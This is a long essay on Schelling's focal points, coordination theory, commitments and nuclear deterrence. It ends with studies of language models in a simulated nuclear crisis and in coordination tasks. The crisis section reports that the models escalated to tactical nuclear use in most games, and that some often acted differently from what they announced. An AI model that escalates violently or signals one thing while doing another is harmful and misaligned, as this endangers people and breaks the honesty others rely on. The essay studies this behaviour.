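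Innocenti gives a less generous account, in which only Harsanyi's approach was fully developed later. Both accounts can be true. Theorists accepted that culture and history may select an equilibrium, but they did much more to develop the mathematics for finding equilibria than to work out which one a given group of people would choose. A theorist who leaves that question to culture and history has conceded Schelling's main point against Harsanyi.

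## Attempts to derive focal points from rationality

Several philosophers and economists have tried to derive focal points from rationality. Some argued that rational players can deduce that they should choose whatever stands out. Others built theories of what players notice and worked out how rational players would act on it. If any of these attempts had succeeded without relying on facts about particular people, it would have refuted Schelling's fourth premise, that no axiom of rationality determines which details two players will both recognise.

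### A game that ought to be easy

Two footballers on the same team have one chance to score. A has the ball, an opponent is closing in on him, and there is no time to shout. He can pass left or right, and B has to start running left or right at the same moment. If both go left, they score with probability 10%. If both go right, it is 11%. Otherwise they have no chance. The payoffs are the percentage chances of a goal:

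| | B: left | B: right |
|---|---|---|
| **A: left** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A: right** | 0, 0 | 11, 11 |

This is a Hi-Lo game, a coordination game in which one way of matching is better for both players than the other. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, the source of the footballers example, Sugden recounts that David Hodgson was the first to notice, in 1967, that the game is puzzling.

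Both should obviously go right, but the puzzle is how to prove it, since both going left is also an equilibrium. Going right is better for A only if he thinks B will go right with a probability above 10/21, or about 48%. If A knows that B is rational, he can infer that B will go wherever B expects A to go, but this returns A to the question of what he himself will do.

In Sugden's story, the team's coach discusses this situation the day before the match and tells both men to go right, because that gives the best chance of a goal. A objects that this is true only if B goes right as well. The coach points out that B is in the room and has heard the same advice. A replies that the coach hasn't given B a reason either. A's objection is correct under the standard theory, in which a player's best choice depends on what he expects the other to do, because the coach has given A no grounds for any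 expectation about B.

Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, examines two attempts to derive the choice of High from rationality in a game where matching on High is worth 6 to each player and matching on Low is worth 3. One is that a player should choose High because its best result is better than Low's and its worst is no worse. This argument fails if we change one payoff, so that the second player gets 7 when he chooses Low and the first chooses High. Low is then better for the second player whatever the first does, and the first can foresee this, so he should choose Low too. But the first player's own payoffs haven't changed, so by this argument he should still choose High, which would get him nothing.

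One might instead assume that the partner is equally likely to choose either option. High is then worth 3 on average and Low 1.5. But if this reasoning is sound, the partner will follow it too and will always choose High, which contradicts the assumption. Colman considers this contradiction fatal to the argument. A defender could correctly reply that the player has only revised a first guess and reached a stable outcome. But if he had first guessed that his partner was 70% likely to choose Low, Low would have been worth 2.1 and High 1.8, and the same process would have led both players to choose Low. So the result depends on the first guess, and common knowledge of rationality doesn't supply one.

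### Two trains from Leicester

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to repair the theory in his 1975 paper "Coordination". He accepted that maximising one's own utility does not settle Hi-Lo, and proposed an extra principle, essentially the payoff-dominance criterion that Harsanyi and Selten later used. The principle never conflicts with the rest of the theory, because it is used only to choose among equilibria.

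Gauthier then used his principle to explain focal points. In an example set in 1910, a traveller from Leicester has told a friend that her train reaches London at 12:05. Both realise, too late to send word, that two trains arrive then, a Midland train at St Pancras and a Great Central train at Marylebone. Neither cares where they meet, but both know that the Midland carries more passengers.

Schelling would have sent them to St Pancras at once. Gauthier thought that rational players could not treat the passenger numbers as a reason, because they make no difference to the payoffs. But he thought the players could redescribe their problem. Instead of choosing between two stations, each chooses whether to seek the salient one or to ignore salience and pick at random. If a meeting is worth 5 to each of them, the game becomes:

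| | Friend seeks salience | Friend ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Traveller seeks salience** | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Traveller ignores it** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

If either of the two people picks at random between the two meeting places, they meet half the time. Both do better if both seek salience, so under Gauthier's principle they should, and they meet at St Pancras.

This is ingenious, and Sugden credits Gauthier with the idea, which later theorists built on, that players choose among options as they themselves describe them. But an admirer of the Great Central could redescribe the same problem as a choice between seeking the quieter railway and ignoring how busy the railways are. The numbers in the table would be identical, and the principle would send both friends to Marylebone. Gauthier preferred his own description because the Midland stands out, which depends on how people travelled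 in 1910 and what they knew about it. The deduction can't begin until both players agree on what stands out, which is the question Schelling was asking.

Sugden also doubts that the principle follows from individual rationality even in Hi-Lo. It prescribes what the footballers should do together, but doesn't explain why either should expect his teammate to follow it. Gauthier's later book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) allows people to act on a joint plan in the prisoner's dilemma if they have some assurance that the others will do so too. Sugden finds it puzzling that Gauthier wouldn't allow this for two footballers who want exactly the same thing.

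### Why choose what stands out?

In 1989 the philosopher Margaret Gilbert raised an objection that applies even when both players know what stands out. Suppose they have agreed that heads is the focal point in a game of heads or tails. In Colman's account of her argument, the first player has a reason to choose heads if he expects the second to choose it. But the second has a reason to choose heads only if she expects the first to. The fact that heads stands out doesn't in itself give either player a reason to choose it, so it doesn't give either a reason to expect the other to choose it.

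The same difficulty applies to promises. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, imagines two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road who can talk first. They agree that both will steer left. If each cares only about the consequences of which way he steers, and both know this, the agreement gives neither driver a reason to steer left unless the other will, and the other faces the same question. Sugden accepts Gilbert's logic and concludes that anyone who wants to call it rational to choose the salient option needs a different conception of rationality.

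The philosopher David Lewis had suggested another way to end the regress. He thought people have a nonrational tendency to pick what stands out when they have no better grounds for choosing. Even a small tendency is enough. If your partner will choose heads 51% of the time, you should choose heads, and if she expects you to work this out, she should choose it too. Sugden notes that, on this account, players can coordinate only because they don't take each other to be perfectly rational.

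Gilbert's argument weakens the position of Schelling's opponents more than his own. Schelling wrote that the players need "an excuse, if not a reason" for treating one equilibrium as special. Sugden reads this as a pragmatic defence of focal points: because people tend to choose what stands out, each of us gains by doing so, and gains more the more widely others do. Mehta and colleagues found in England that 87% of people chose heads. Anyone who has seen that figure has an excellent reason to choose heads, but the reason depends on observation. Schelling had claimed that we need observation to know which details players recognise. If Gilbert is right, then on the standard conception of rationality we also need observation to get from recognising a detail to acting on it.

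### What players notice

Later theorists included what players notice in their models. In his 1995 theory of focal points, Sugden let each player attach his own labels to the options. Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics describe these labels as drawn from a probability distribution and correlated between players because of a shared culture. For example, if the options are cards, the players can't coordinate by taking "the second card", since they may have laid the cards out in different orders. Each can only follow a rule about what he sees, such as "take the brighter card".

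For example, suppose there are two cards, and the same card looks brighter to both players 80% of the time. If both pick the card that looks brighter, they match 80% of the time. But if a lamp between them throws glare on a different card for each player, they might agree on which is brighter only 10% of the time, and would do better to pick at random. A theorist who knows how often the players agree can calculate which rule is best, but he cannot deduce from rationality alone that the lamp is there.

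The economist Michael Bacharach developed a similar idea into variable frame theory. Its central claim is that people play a game rationally, but nonrational characteristics, such as what they perceive, determine which game they play (Bacharach and Bernasconi 1997, *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*). A player's frame consists of the attributes he thinks about. He can choose "the circle" only if he has noticed that one of the shapes is a circle.

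In one of Bacharach's examples, which Sugden describes, two players each see the same ten shapes and win if they mark the same one. Nine are indistinguishable triangles and one is a circle. A player who sees them this way has three options. He can pick any shape at random, pick any triangle at random, or choose the circle. If both players take the same option, they match with probability 1/10, 1/9 or 1 respectively. The game has become a Hi-Lo game with the circle as the best equilibrium, much as Gauthier's did. Gauthier's players choose how to describe their problem, whereas Bacharach's descriptions depend on what each player happens to notice. Sugden points out that Bacharach's approach suits an empirical theory better.

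A harder case shows how much coordination depends on what the players notice. Two players who can't talk each pick one of ten wine glasses, and they win if they pick the same one. Two of the glasses have identical red stems, which both players see. One of the others has a hairline crack, which each player independently notices with probability *v*. The remaining seven are alike.

If everyone picks a red-stemmed glass, they match half the time. Suppose instead that those who notice the crack choose the cracked glass, while the rest pick a red stem. Both players notice the crack with probability *v*², and then they always match. Neither notices it with probability (1 − *v*)², and then they match half the time. If only one notices it, they miss. Their chance of a match is therefore

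*v*² + (1 − *v*)²/2

This is greater than 1/2 when 3*v*²/2 > *v*, that is, when *v* is greater than 2/3. Using the crack raises the chance of a match to 66% if 80% of people notice it, but lowers the chance to 44% if 60% do.

If everyone who sees the crack uses it, a player who has seen it matches with probability *v*, so he does better with the crack than with the red stems when *v* is above 1/2. When *v* is 60%, he would like everyone who sees the crack to use it, although pairs of players would do worse on average. The chance of a match for players who miss the crack would fall from 50% to 20%.

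The players can also get stuck with a bad rule. Suppose *v* is 0.4 and everyone who sees the crack chooses the cracked glass. A player who has seen it matches 40% of the time by choosing that glass and 30% of the time by choosing a red stem, so he has no reason to change. Pairs match only 34% of the time on average, though they would match half the time if everyone chose a red stem.

All of this follows by algebra once we know *v*, but *v* depends on eyesight, lighting and how much attention people pay to glassware. A player can't find it by introspection, because he either sees the crack or doesn't. Bacharach and Bernasconi tested how people deal with such a trade-off. Their theory implies that players who can only pick at random from some class of objects will weigh how small the class is against the probability that their partner has thought of that class. They report that their experiment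 confirmed this and most of the theory's other claims about such games.

### Thinking as a team, or one step ahead

None of this explains why a player who has noticed the circle should choose it, since Gilbert's objection applies to any Hi-Lo game. Bacharach and Sugden both came to favour team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what I expect of him?" He looks for the combination of choices that is best for the team and does his part in it, without first predicting what his partner will do, so the footballers both go right.

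If team reasoning is rational, reason does solve Hi-Lo. It is hard to see what mistake the footballers are making, so it seems fair to grant the defenders of pure theory this much. Schelling's argument depends on games whose payoffs don't single out an outcome, and Hi-Lo arguably isn't one of them. But team reasoning does very little to help Holmes and Moriarty when they both want to meet. The correct plan is for both to get off at the same station, but neither can carry it out because it doesn't specify which station. *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule 2017) observes that team reasoning can't break the symmetry of a pure coordination game with two options.

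Team reasoning can do more when there are three or more options. Suppose two players choose from the list 10, 10, 10, 9, and each wins the amount shown if they pick the same item. If nothing distinguishes the three 10s, two players who both choose a 10 match one time in three and average 3.33 each, while two who both choose 9 get 9 each. In an experiment that Bardsley and Ule cite, 9 was the most common choice. Another list was Ford, Ferrari, Porsche, Jaguar, with the same prize for any match, and most often players chose Ford. They could see the list as one ordinary make of car and three luxury ones. But Jaguar is the only one that is also an animal, and a team of zoologists might have matched by choosing it. Players who use team reasoning will choose the odd one out, but they have to get a shared idea of what makes an option odd from somewhere else.

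Cognitive hierarchy theory is a rival explanation that doesn't require players to reason as a team. It assumes that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Level 0 players choose without thinking about their partner. Level 1 players choose the best reply to level 0, level 2 players reply to a mixture of the levels below, and so on. To get a prediction, a theorist has to specify how level 0 players choose and how many players are at each level. In one version, level 0 players pick whatever appeals to them or catches their eye, which is close to Lewis's idea, and in another they pick at random.

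Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested team reasoning against the account based on what appeals to people. They compared what people picked freely, what they guessed others would pick, and what they chose when trying to match. If people coordinate by predicting what others would pick freely, their most common answer when matching should also be common when they pick freely or guess. If they reason as a team, they may settle on the odd one out even when few would pick it freely or expect others to. The Ford is probably an example, since few people would take it given a free choice.

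Their Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, while their Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory. These results don't justify conclusions about the Dutch and the English in general. But if people reason differently in different situations, someone giving advice about these games has to find out how the players reason as well as what they notice. For example, a team reasoner who chooses the odd one out can fail to match the choice of a partner who is trying to guess the team reasoner's favourite.

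The version with random choice at level 0 is harder to distinguish from team reasoning, because it also predicts 9 and Ford once players see the lists in the way described. Bardsley and Ule therefore used a game that penalizes mismatches heavily. Two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. Both win that amount if their numbers match, and both lose the larger number if they don't. The team does best if both name 10. Against a partner who picks at random, however, naming 10 loses 8 on average, while the best replies, 2 and 3, lose an average of 5.2.

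Of 44 people in Amsterdam, 28 named 10 when they were playing with another person who chose freely, and only 7% named 2 or 3. When a computer drew the partner's number at random, just six people named 10. So they understood the danger of high numbers, and most of them trusted a human partner to name 10 anyway. (They weren't especially good at replying to the random draw. Their favourite number was 1, which loses slightly more on average than 2 or 3.)

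To rule out the possibility that players chose 10 just because it is a popular number, Bardsley and Ule ran three more versions in which the best match was 7, 8 or 5. In one, the players had to work out that 8!/7! is 8, because a match on that number paid in full and any other match paid half. About half of the players chose the team's best number in each version. Choices drifted somewhat towards low numbers, as one would expect if a few players doubted their partner's arithmetic.

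These results favour team reasoning over best replies to random play, but a third of the players in the simplest version made choices that neither theory explains. Even if team reasoning had explained every choice, that would not have vindicated deduction from the payoffs alone. The numbers game, like Hi-Lo, has a single best outcome, so the players didn't need labels.

### Players with no names for things

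Both team reasoning and variable frame theory rely on descriptions that the players already share. Colman illustrates how much these can matter with an example from David Hume. A German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard find three bottles of wine, a Rhenish, a Burgundy and a port, and quarrel over how to divide them. There are six ways to give them one bottle each, and the obvious one is to give each man the wine of his own country, or in the Spaniard's case port from neighbouring Portugal. If the descriptions leave out where the wines and the men come from, the six ways look the same.

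In 1990 Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller asked how players could coordinate if they had no common names for their options. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics say the question is when two players in a repeated game can use the history of their play to reach an equilibrium in which they always match.

Suppose two people must each go through one of three identical doors, and win if they choose the same one. They play repeatedly, and after each round both see which doors they used. In the first round they can only pick at random, so they match one time in three. If they miss, exactly one door remains that neither has tried, and they are certain to match in the second round if both go there. If they match the first time, they should both go back to the same door, because they couldn't tell the other two apart.

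With only two doors they do worse. After a miss, each can stay or switch, and they match only if exactly one of them switches. They can't work out from their history which one should switch, so they toss coins again, and need two rounds on average to get their first match. With three doors the average is 5/3, because the extra door makes a match less likely in the first round but gives them a door to agree on in the second.

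This is the most serious challenge to Schelling in this literature. The players create a focal point themselves, so they need no common culture, language or sense of what is prominent. A theorist can work out in advance how they should use that focal point. This requires no psychology, though it does require some team reasoning, since each player must do his part in the best plan for both.

The method doesn't always give a single answer, though. Once the players with two doors have matched, they can keep matching by always returning to the same door. They would do equally well by both changing doors every time, though most people would find that perverse. With four doors, a miss in the first round leaves two used doors and two unused ones. If both players choose from the unused pair, they have an even chance of matching, and the same is true of the used pair. If they choose from different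 pairs, they are sure to miss. Each player needs to know which pair the other will find more natural, so the second round again depends on what players recognise.

The method also needs a second round. Schelling's parachutists and the couple in the department store want to meet the first time.

### Would it help to notice everything?

A defender of reason might object that *v* measures a human limitation. An ideally rational player would notice every mark, including the crack in the glass, so *v* would be 1 for every mark between two such players.

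We can test this idea with the framework of Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics. They imagine that each player, new to the game, hires a game theorist as a consultant. Without conferring, the two consultants each write down the game and make a recommendation that must satisfy three axioms. It must be a Nash equilibrium, assign equal probability to options that the frame doesn't distinguish, and give the same advice to players in the same position.

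Suppose that the players must choose the same one of four objects, and that the objects look alike. The only possible recommendation is to choose each with probability 1/4. If one object looks different, there are three possible recommendations: choose the odd one, pick at random from the other three, or pick at random from all four. If the players can sort the objects into *k* distinguishable classes, there are 2^*k* − 1 possible recommendations, one for each nonempty combination of classes, which makes fifteen when they can tell all four objects apart.

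So the more the players notice, the more equilibria they have to choose from. One could narrow the list by requiring the recommendation that gives the best chance of a match. With one odd object, this leaves a single recommendation, which the consultants can give without having seen such objects before. But if every object is different, four of the fifteen recommendations guarantee a match, one for each object. A player who notices everything then has as many equally good options as one who sees only the payoff table. Similarly, in Schelling's tax problem, the players coordinated on income until he gave them more facts about the taxpayers.

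If two of the four objects are of one kind and two of another, and nobody has seen either kind before, neither kind is rarer. The consultants can then only recommend picking at random from all four, unless the players share a ranking of the two kinds. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics call such a ranking a meta-norm. They assume that the players have one and that both know it, and say explicitly that they won't explore what it is.

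An ideal player could ignore most of what he sees and attend to a single feature, but his partner would have to attend to the same one. Perhaps any rational mind would recognise some features as simpler than others, and being the only one of its kind is a good candidate. This feature picks out the circle among the triangles. But when all the objects differ from one another, each is the only one of some kind, so each player needs to know which kinds the other finds natural.

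These theories therefore do not refute premise 4, but they make it narrower than Schelling's talk of hints and jokes suggests. Given a frame, a theorist can often calculate what players should do, sometimes with surprising results, such as choosing 9 over 10. The theorist still has to observe what the players notice and how they rank it, and the evidence from Amsterdam and Nottingham suggests that the theorist should also check how they reason. The clearest exception is the pair with three doors, who need only one observation of each other.

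## What logic settles about threats and commitments, and what must be observed

Schelling's best-known results concern players who gain by giving up some of their own freedom. He reached most of these results by deduction, working out what rational players would do without running an experiment.

### Tying your own hands

A strategic move, in Schelling's sense, gets another person to choose in your favour by changing what he expects you to do. The simplest is a commitment, in which you visibly restrict your own later choices in a way that is hard to reverse. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000 if he had to. The buyer can say that he won't go above $16,000, but the seller knows that he would pay $19,000 rather than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000.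 Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 with the forfeit, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse it. The seller can then take $16,000 or keep the house.

A threat is a commitment to respond in a certain way if someone does something you don't want, even though you would then prefer not to. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot him is a threat. Schelling called it a warning if you say you will call the police, because you would want to do that anyway. Luce and Raiffa had assumed that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the other person more than the one who makes it. Schelling showed that this is wrong. If a man at breakfast has really made it certain that he will shoot himself unless you pass him the last slice of toast, you will pass it, even though he would be hurt more than you.

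A promise is, roughly, a commitment that the other person can hold you to or release you from. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. This right helps a company borrow, because lenders would be reluctant to lend to a company that nobody could sue. Threats often need accompanying promises. A government that threatens to hunt down spies at any cost gives them no reason to come forward unless it also promises them immunity.

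### A game Row wins by penalising himself

In Schelling's fifth chapter, two players, Row and Column, play the following game. Column chooses first, and Row sees that choice before making his own. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column: I | Column: II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: i** | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Row: ii** | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

If Column chooses I, Row's best reply is i, and Column gets 5. If Column chooses II, Row's best reply is ii, and Column gets 2. So Column chooses I, and Row gets only 2.

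Suppose Row commits himself to ii before Column chooses, by agreeing to lose 5 if he plays i. Column can see that Row will play ii whatever Column chooses. Column would get 1 from I and 2 from II, so he chooses II, and Row gets 5.

We can solve the game more formally by treating the commitment as part of Row's strategy. Row can commit himself to i, to ii or to neither, and in each case he has four possible rules for replying to Column, which makes 12 strategies. Column has to decide what to do in each of Row's three cases, which makes eight. One strategy dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Ten of Row's 12 strategies are dominated straight away, such as committing to ii and then paying the penalty to play i. Since neither of the two that remain involves committing to i, Column's eight plans reduce to four:

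| | I in either case | I, but II if Row commits | II, but I if Row commits | II in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row stays uncommitted** | 2, 5 | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |
| **Row commits to ii** | 0, 1 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

Column's second plan dominates his first and third, so we can strike those out. In the two remaining columns, Row always gets 5 by committing, but may get only 2 if he doesn't. We therefore strike out Row's option of staying uncommitted, and the solution gives Row 5 and Column 2. This result requires no knowledge of psychology and is as secure as any in game theory.

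### Why worse options can help

Row's only change was to lower two of his payoffs, from 2 and 1 to −3 and −4. If they had been that low from the start, he would have won without doing anything. The 2 he could get from playing i was a weakness, because it let Column count on him to give in.

The same reasoning explains why a heavy fine for paying blackmail can protect the potential victim. It also explains why the secret ballot has to be mandatory. Because a voter can't prove how he voted, nobody gains by bribing or threatening him. Schelling mentions an unofficial report that when the US Treasury froze Communist Chinese assets during the Korean War, it also deliberately froze some that belonged to other people. Owners who couldn't send money to China were poor targets for anyone threatening their relatives there.

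Row's plan works only if Column finds out about it, whereas Holmes had to keep his plan hidden from Moriarty. The penalty must also be more than 2. If it were only 1, Row would still rather play i after Column chose I, since 2 − 1 is more than 0. Column would know this and choose I, and Row would end up with 1, which is worse than if he had never tried to commit himself.

### What the deduction takes for granted

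The solution assumes that Row can commit himself before Column chooses. To see how much depends on this, Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" gets the house at that price, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". If they bargain by post, both may sign their letters before either arrives, and then there is no sale. If the words bind only the members of one sect, those members have an advantage over everybody else.

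No real society has such a simple device. Not everyone has a reputation to stake. A negotiator may be able to commit himself by pointing to a law that limits what he can agree to, but not if his opponent knows the legislature can quickly change it. Schelling therefore called the question of who can commit himself, and how, "mainly an empirical and institutional one".

Column also has to notice the commitment and believe it. Suppose he does both with probability *q*, and otherwise chooses I as before. Row then gets 5 if Column believes him, but if Column doesn't, the best Row can do is keep his commitment and get nothing. Row's expected payoff is 5*q*, compared with 2 if he doesn't commit himself, so he should commit himself only if *q* is above 0.4.

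Algebra gives the 0.4 but not *q*. A man who says he will stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more convincing if his eyes are bloodshot. A child who is already crying too loudly to hear a threat is immune to it. During the Detroit race riot of 1943, state troops succeeded where the local police had failed, and Schelling suspected that outsiders were harder for a mob to intimidate because they were worse at picking up its threats, an idea he would not have got from a payoff table.

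### Reading an act the same way

Even a threat that the other side hears and believes can fail if the two sides disagree about what it covers. If I threaten to punish "aggression" without saying where it begins, we will both be tempted to agree that whatever happens wasn't aggression, since neither of us wants the punishment. Threats therefore tend to attach to visible acts that may not matter much in themselves, such as carrying a weapon.

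Reprisals are harder still, because the other side has to recognise a reprisal as a roughly proportionate response to a particular act, or it looks like a new attack. Schelling thought that adversaries have to develop shared norms about which retaliation fits which offence, partly by precedent, much as a tradition forms. In Flood's hundred-round game, players could communicate only through their choices. One of them might cheat a little on the pattern they had settled into, and the other would have to punish him by departing from it too. To the player being punished, this could look like a mistake or a proposal for a new pattern.

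A friendly act is just as hard to interpret. Schelling cites an experiment by the psychologist Morton Deutsch in which pairs played two rounds of a game, and each player could cooperate or not. Players who had been uncooperative in the first round, and then learned that their partner had cooperated, tended to conclude that the partner didn't care or hadn't understood the game, rather than taking the cooperation as an offer.

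Schelling's most important example is the line between nuclear and other weapons. By the late 1950s, some nuclear weapons were small enough for ground troops to use much like artillery, and some strategists argued that they should count as just another weapon. Schelling thought this might be true of their effects but was irrelevant to keeping a war limited. As with poison gas, "none at all" is a limit that two enemies can recognise without talking, whereas no particular size of nuclear weapon is an obvious place to stop. He proposed a test in which people each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize if they all write the same one. He predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would match one another and that the rest would match few others or none, but he reported no results.

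If Schelling was right, the line between nuclear and conventional weapons exists because both sides expect it to, and either side can strengthen or weaken it. A government that wanted more freedom to use nuclear weapons could blur the line by using nuclear explosives to move earth. Merely discussing a test ban would probably sharpen it. A single use in war might destroy it permanently. Someone who knew everything about what the weapons do to cities and armies, but nothing about these expectations, would not know the line existed.

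### Did game theory predict a nuclear war?

No government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, argues that game theory predicted a nuclear attack. In his view, the superpowers faced a prisoner's dilemma that they would play only once, so each should have attacked if both cared only about themselves and a first strike had some chance of destroying the other's ability or will to retaliate. Von Neumann did urge an early attack on the Soviet Union. Since the attack never came, Field concludes that the theory is of little use for predicting or guiding behaviour in such conflicts, and that a science of deterrence has to be built on observation. He quotes Schelling's sixth chapter in support.

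Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, replies that Field has chosen the wrong game, because deterrence is about retaliation and nobody can retaliate in a prisoner's dilemma. Zagare keeps Field's ranking of outcomes, with 4 for winning, 3 for peace, 2 for nuclear war and 1 for losing, but lets a state that has waited strike back if the other attacks. It will strike back, because it prefers nuclear war to losing. If the other state waits, a state therefore gets 2 by attacking and 3 by waiting, so peace is an equilibrium. War is also an equilibrium, because a state does no better by waiting if the other attacks.

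I think Zagare could have gone further. If we eliminate dominated strategies, as in the commitment game, we first remove waiting without retaliating. Once neither side will do that, attacking always yields 2, while waiting but retaliating if attacked yields 3 if the other side waits and 2 if it attacks. Both sides can then deduce from reason alone that they should keep the peace. But this result depends on a state losing nothing by being hit first. If striking second in a war is even slightly worse than striking first, a state that is sure of being attacked should attack, and war becomes as stable an equilibrium as peace. Each side's best choice then depends on what it has come to expect of the other, as it does for Myerson's islanders.

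Zagare criticizes Schelling as strongly as he criticizes Field. Schelling often used the game of chicken, in which war is worse than losing, so a state that has been attacked would prefer not to retaliate. He suggested that it might help to seem less than fully rational. Zagare objects that Schelling's superpowers are rational when they are being deterred and irrational when they are deterring. This is a fair criticism of the advice to seem irrational, but it doesn't apply to commitment. Row is rational when he keeps his commitment, because the penalty has made ii his best choice. A government can do something similar by stationing troops where they can't retreat, or by leaving the decision to an ally with more to lose.

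Zagare says that game theory does not determine which rules, preferences and information a model should assume, and that only evidence can decide between logically consistent models. He also cites statistical studies of many crises that cast doubt on whether Schelling's bargaining tactics work. He leaves open whether deterrence helped keep the peace, since it would have been unnecessary if neither side wanted to attack.

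### Language models in a simulated crisis

Researchers can't rerun the Cold War, but they can have language models play through a crisis repeatedly and read the reasoning the models produce. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then simultaneously chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions were described in words and ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played a leader 14 times, including both leaders in one game against a copy of itself.

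| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went at least as far as using tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Went at least as far as threatening a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72–75% | 50% | 72–75% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent accidents. Both times, though, GPT-5.2 had already chosen something extreme.

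Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. A better comparison would be with people playing the same game. Payne describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared earlier models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. In Payne's simulation every game also produced a winner, and a nuclear strike could be the winning move, so the models may have seen less common interest in avoiding one than real leaders would. (*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) takes this kind of testing beyond escalation to proliferation and arms control.)

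Some of the results are what we would expect from the logic of commitment. After a model took nuclear action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and 18% when the action involved using tactical weapons. Payne treats this as a failure of deterrence, but a model that made a nuclear move was not bound to do anything on the next turn, and its announcements put only its credibility at risk. It also couldn't make a binding promise to stop if its opponent gave way, and Row would have done badly under these rules too.

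GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline. This is also unsurprising, because it usually announced restraint and then showed it, so its opponents could safely push further. GPT-5.2 was far more violent when a game had a fixed last turn. It went as far as tactical nuclear use in every such game, compared with 17% of the games without a deadline. A good reputation is less useful as the end approaches, so some change in this direction makes sense. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the difference.

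The same logic doesn't explain why the three models behaved so differently in the same game. Claude's highest level of escalation was typically about the same with or without a deadline. At low levels, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels, its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time and almost never fell short of them. Its opponents could see this in their records of earlier turns, but they failed to adapt. Gemini often described its unpredictability as an asset, much as Schelling might have advised, yet it won only four of its 12 games against other models. That record is weak evidence about the tactic, because the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

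No model made a concession in any of the 329 turns, even when losing badly, although eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never went further than returning to the starting position. This matters for the theory because a threat works by leaving the other side a lesser evil to choose. Column gives way to Row because 2 is better than 1. If an opponent won't consider giving way, even a perfectly credible threat will only commit both sides to the damage.

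According to Payne, all three models treated crossing Schelling's line between conventional and nuclear weapons as different in kind from the other steps, though their instructions gave no detailed guidance about such thresholds. They still crossed it in most games. For Schelling, the line's authority came from each side's expectation that the other would respect it, and a model can identify the line without predicting that its opponent will respect it.

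## How language models coordinate without communicating

The models in Payne's simulation had to manage a long crisis, whereas the people who answered Schelling's questionnaires only had to choose an answer that a partner would also give. Several research groups have now put similar questions to language models, so we can compare how well copies of one model, different models and people do on nearly the same task.

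Ballestero and colleagues gave 301 Americans and 16 language models the same tasks. The tasks were to name twelve things, such as a city, a colour, a month and a positive number, either freely (the picking treatment), for a reward if a partner gave the same answer (coordination), or for a reward if the partner gave a different one (divergence). People and models were never paired with each other. Each model answered each question 50 times per treatment with no memory of its other answers, so the experimenters could calculate how often it agreed with a copy of itself and with other models.

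### What the payoffs predict

A theorist who knew only the payoffs could not tell the answers apart, and could only advise choosing each with the same probability. With *n* possible answers, the chance of a match is then 1/*n*, as Crawford noted. Ballestero and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee a better result, whether the aim is to match or to differ.

Two players who followed this advice would name the same month one time in 12, the same letter one time in 26, and the same city hardly ever. (Nobody could follow it for positive numbers, because there is no way to give infinitely many numbers the same probability.) Even if each of the other ten questions had only a hundred possible answers, the average agreement rate would be below 2%, both for players trying to match and for players trying to differ. The actual rates were these:

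| | Picking | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

When players are rewarded for making the same choice, the predicted payoffs are very wrong for both people and copies of a model, and most wrong for the copies. When players are rewarded for making different choices, the prediction is nearly right for people but still far off for copies, which would have done much better by following the theorist's advice to choose at random.

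### Habit, reasoning or convention?

Two copies of a model could give the same answer out of shared habit, because each would have given it anyway. They could also reach the same answer by each reasoning about what the other is likely to choose. Or they might both use what they learned from human writing about which answers people conventionally treat as obvious.

Habit, which the picking treatment measures, accounts for much of the agreement. Copies agreed 58% of the time in this treatment, where they had no reason to, and pairs of models that often agreed in it also tended to agree more in the other two. The incentive to match appeared to add only 14 percentage points. But the coordination instructions also told the models to think thoroughly, which the picking instructions did not. When Ballestero and colleagues added this instruction to the picking treatment, agreement between copies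 fell from 57% to 45% among the 14 models still available. The incentive therefore probably added more than 14 points.

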